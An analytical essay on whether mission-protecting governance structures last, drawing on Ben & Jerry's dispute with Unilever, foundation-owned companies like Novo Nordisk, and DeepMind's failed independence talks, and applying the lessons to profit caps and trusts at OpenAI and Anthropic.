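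When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board on which nine independent directors chose their own successors. The board was responsible for the social mission and protecting the brand, and it could block uses of the trademark. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

Unilever and the board kept their disagreements private for two decades, and the board seems to have won at least one of them. By the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected.

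The arrangement broke down in 2021 over the directors' refusal to renew the Israeli licensee's contract. They objected to sales in the occupied territories, but Israeli law barred the licensee from refusing to sell there while selling in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever stock, and the licensee sued. In a 2022 settlement, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to the brand, but only under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever twice. To settle the first suit, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, but the two sides then fought over which groups should receive it.

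Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner introduced a nine-year term limit for the independent directors and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified the chair and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

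Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and also defeated their own aim. They think OpenAI's board did both in 2023. In their view, investors should prefer a structure like Anthropic's, in which a supermajority of stockholders may be able to remove the guardians. They expect few companies to choose guardians without such an override. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not adopt guardians at the AI companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

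### How much one ice cream company can prove

The evidence that the directors cost Unilever billions is weak. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever very quickly lost almost $10 billion of its roughly $150 billion market value, or about 6%. They acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. A news report they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices.

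Gioino gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, and says the shares fell by more than a fifth in half a year. A fifth of $150 billion would be $30 billion, so these figures don't quite match. In January 2022, near the end of that half year, investors also reacted badly to Unilever's failed bid for the drug company GSK's consumer health business. The states' sales can't explain much of the loss, since they came to less than $1 billion. The boycott probably hurt Unilever, but nobody has separated its effect from the other causes.

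There is better support for the claim that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. But the licensee's ice cream no longer carries their brand's English name, and Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

The Ben & Jerry's directors had only a few specific powers, and Unilever could give away the Israeli business because it controlled the rest of the company. The OpenAI Foundation chooses every director of OpenAI and can block a sale of its main assets, so a parent company couldn't go around it in the same way. The Ben & Jerry's case might therefore be an argument for giving guardians more power. Unilever and the directors also disagreed over whether the mission covered the dispute at all. It would be much harder to argue that a safety dispute falls outside an AI company's mission.

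Fried and Reiter accept that the arrangement would not be a failure if it harmed investors but prevented something worse. They say they don't know whether society is better off with such guardians at OpenAI. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

The Ben & Jerry's case is more useful as evidence about how long limits last. The company's independent board had detailed contracts and no stockholder override, but after 25 years the company's owner still left the board with no independent directors. If a court upholds the new term limit, other owners may try the same method.

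### Companies that foundations have controlled for decades

Foundation control has lasted much longer at other companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but 77% of the votes, and it has kept real power over the company. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after the foundation demanded a faster overhaul of the board.

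In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. Research reviewed in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds that foundation-owned companies are also relatively profitable, though scholars disagree about how well the structure lasts. These companies may do better partly because founders are more likely to leave a foundation a healthy company than a failing one.

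Fried and Reiter argue that the example of Novo Nordisk should not reassure OpenAI's investors. Novo Nordisk's foundation pays for medical research and other causes out of the company's dividends, so it wants the company to make money. The trust that controls Hershey supports a school in the same way. The OpenAI Foundation also gains from profits, but its mission may require it to stop a profitable product.

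Some companies have kept missions that do reduce profits, but these companies have no outside investors. Patagonia's founder and his family gave all the company's voting shares to a trust and the rest to a nonprofit. At the engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares, while a separate trust holds nearly all the votes. Neither company has shareholders who would gain by removing the mission.

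Foundation control has a good record where it costs other investors little or where there are no other investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have sold huge amounts of stock to investors who expect a return, and both companies have missions that could reduce that return. The Danish research offers little evidence on whether foundation control would survive a conflict between the mission and investors' returns.

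It does suggest that companies are better at keeping the foundation's purpose separate from the managers' interests when there is some distance between the foundation's directors and the people running the business. OpenAI's two boards have nearly the same members, so there is little such distance.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

After Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014, the lab's founders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They believed no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without agreeing.

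DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company waived £1.1 billion of its debts that year. Its researchers could have threatened to leave, but they would have had to find someone else to pay for their computers. Google would have given up control of a valuable technology for very little, much like the nonprofit in the opening example if it gave up its $2 billion claim for free. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab.

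Anthropic's founders provided for what became the Trust in their first investment documents, when investors could accept the terms or decline to invest. This gave the founders far more leverage than DeepMind had, and they had to give up less.

### Do higher stakes make removal more likely?

Capped investors have more reason to challenge a cap as the company becomes more valuable. Suppose a legal challenge to the 20-times cap at Tern, the fictional company, would cost the early investor $1 billion and had a 5% chance of success. The challenge would pay off on average only if removing the cap gained the investor more than $20 billion, which would require Tern to be worth more than $150 billion in a sale. At $1 trillion, the investor would gain $190 billion, so a challenge could make sense even with a less than 1% chance of success.

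The nonprofit's possible loss grows as fast as the investors' possible gain, so in principle it should spend as much on the fight over the cap as they do. But investors keep what they win, while the nonprofit's directors are defending money for other people, so the directors have less personal incentive. The imbalance would be even greater under a windfall clause that paid everyone on Earth, because no single beneficiary would have much reason to defend it.

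High stakes also attract scrutiny, which can protect a limit. OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control drew public letters, press coverage and scrutiny from two attorneys general, and the company dropped it. But OpenAI still removed the profit cap. The attorneys general cared more about who controlled OpenAI than about how much its investors could earn, and investors had made their funding conditional on removing the cap. So higher stakes probably make removal more likely, but mainly for limits on investors' returns at companies that still need funding.

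Requiring an outsider's consent protects a limit only if the outsider wants to keep it. Requiring approval from a court or an attorney general would at least force the company to explain the change in public. California's current right to advance notice of some changes is a weaker protection.

Published terms let outsiders notice when a company is weakening a limit. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how fast its caps were rising, so few people could judge what the nonprofit was giving up. Before Anthropic's listing, its charter allowed an unpublished agreement with investors to require approval from 61% of the directors, or from one director chosen by investors, for certain matters. The Trust's four of seven seats come to 57%, below that threshold, so Fried and Reiter could not tell how much power its majority gave it.

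Independence from new funding may be the most important protection, and neither company has it yet. The windfall clause has an advantage over a profit cap here because it requires large payments only from a company with enormous profits, which would have little need to please new investors. However, the company's existing shareholders would still want to keep the money.

A company can avoid much of this by giving shares to an independent charity early. The charity would need ordinary voting rights, protection against unfair new share issues, and directors the company doesn't choose. Investors could still dilute its stake or persuade it to sell too soon, but they couldn't take the shares back just by getting the company to reverse its decision. Anthropic's board could do this with the shares in its Public Benefit Fund, which the board can probably still reclaim for now.
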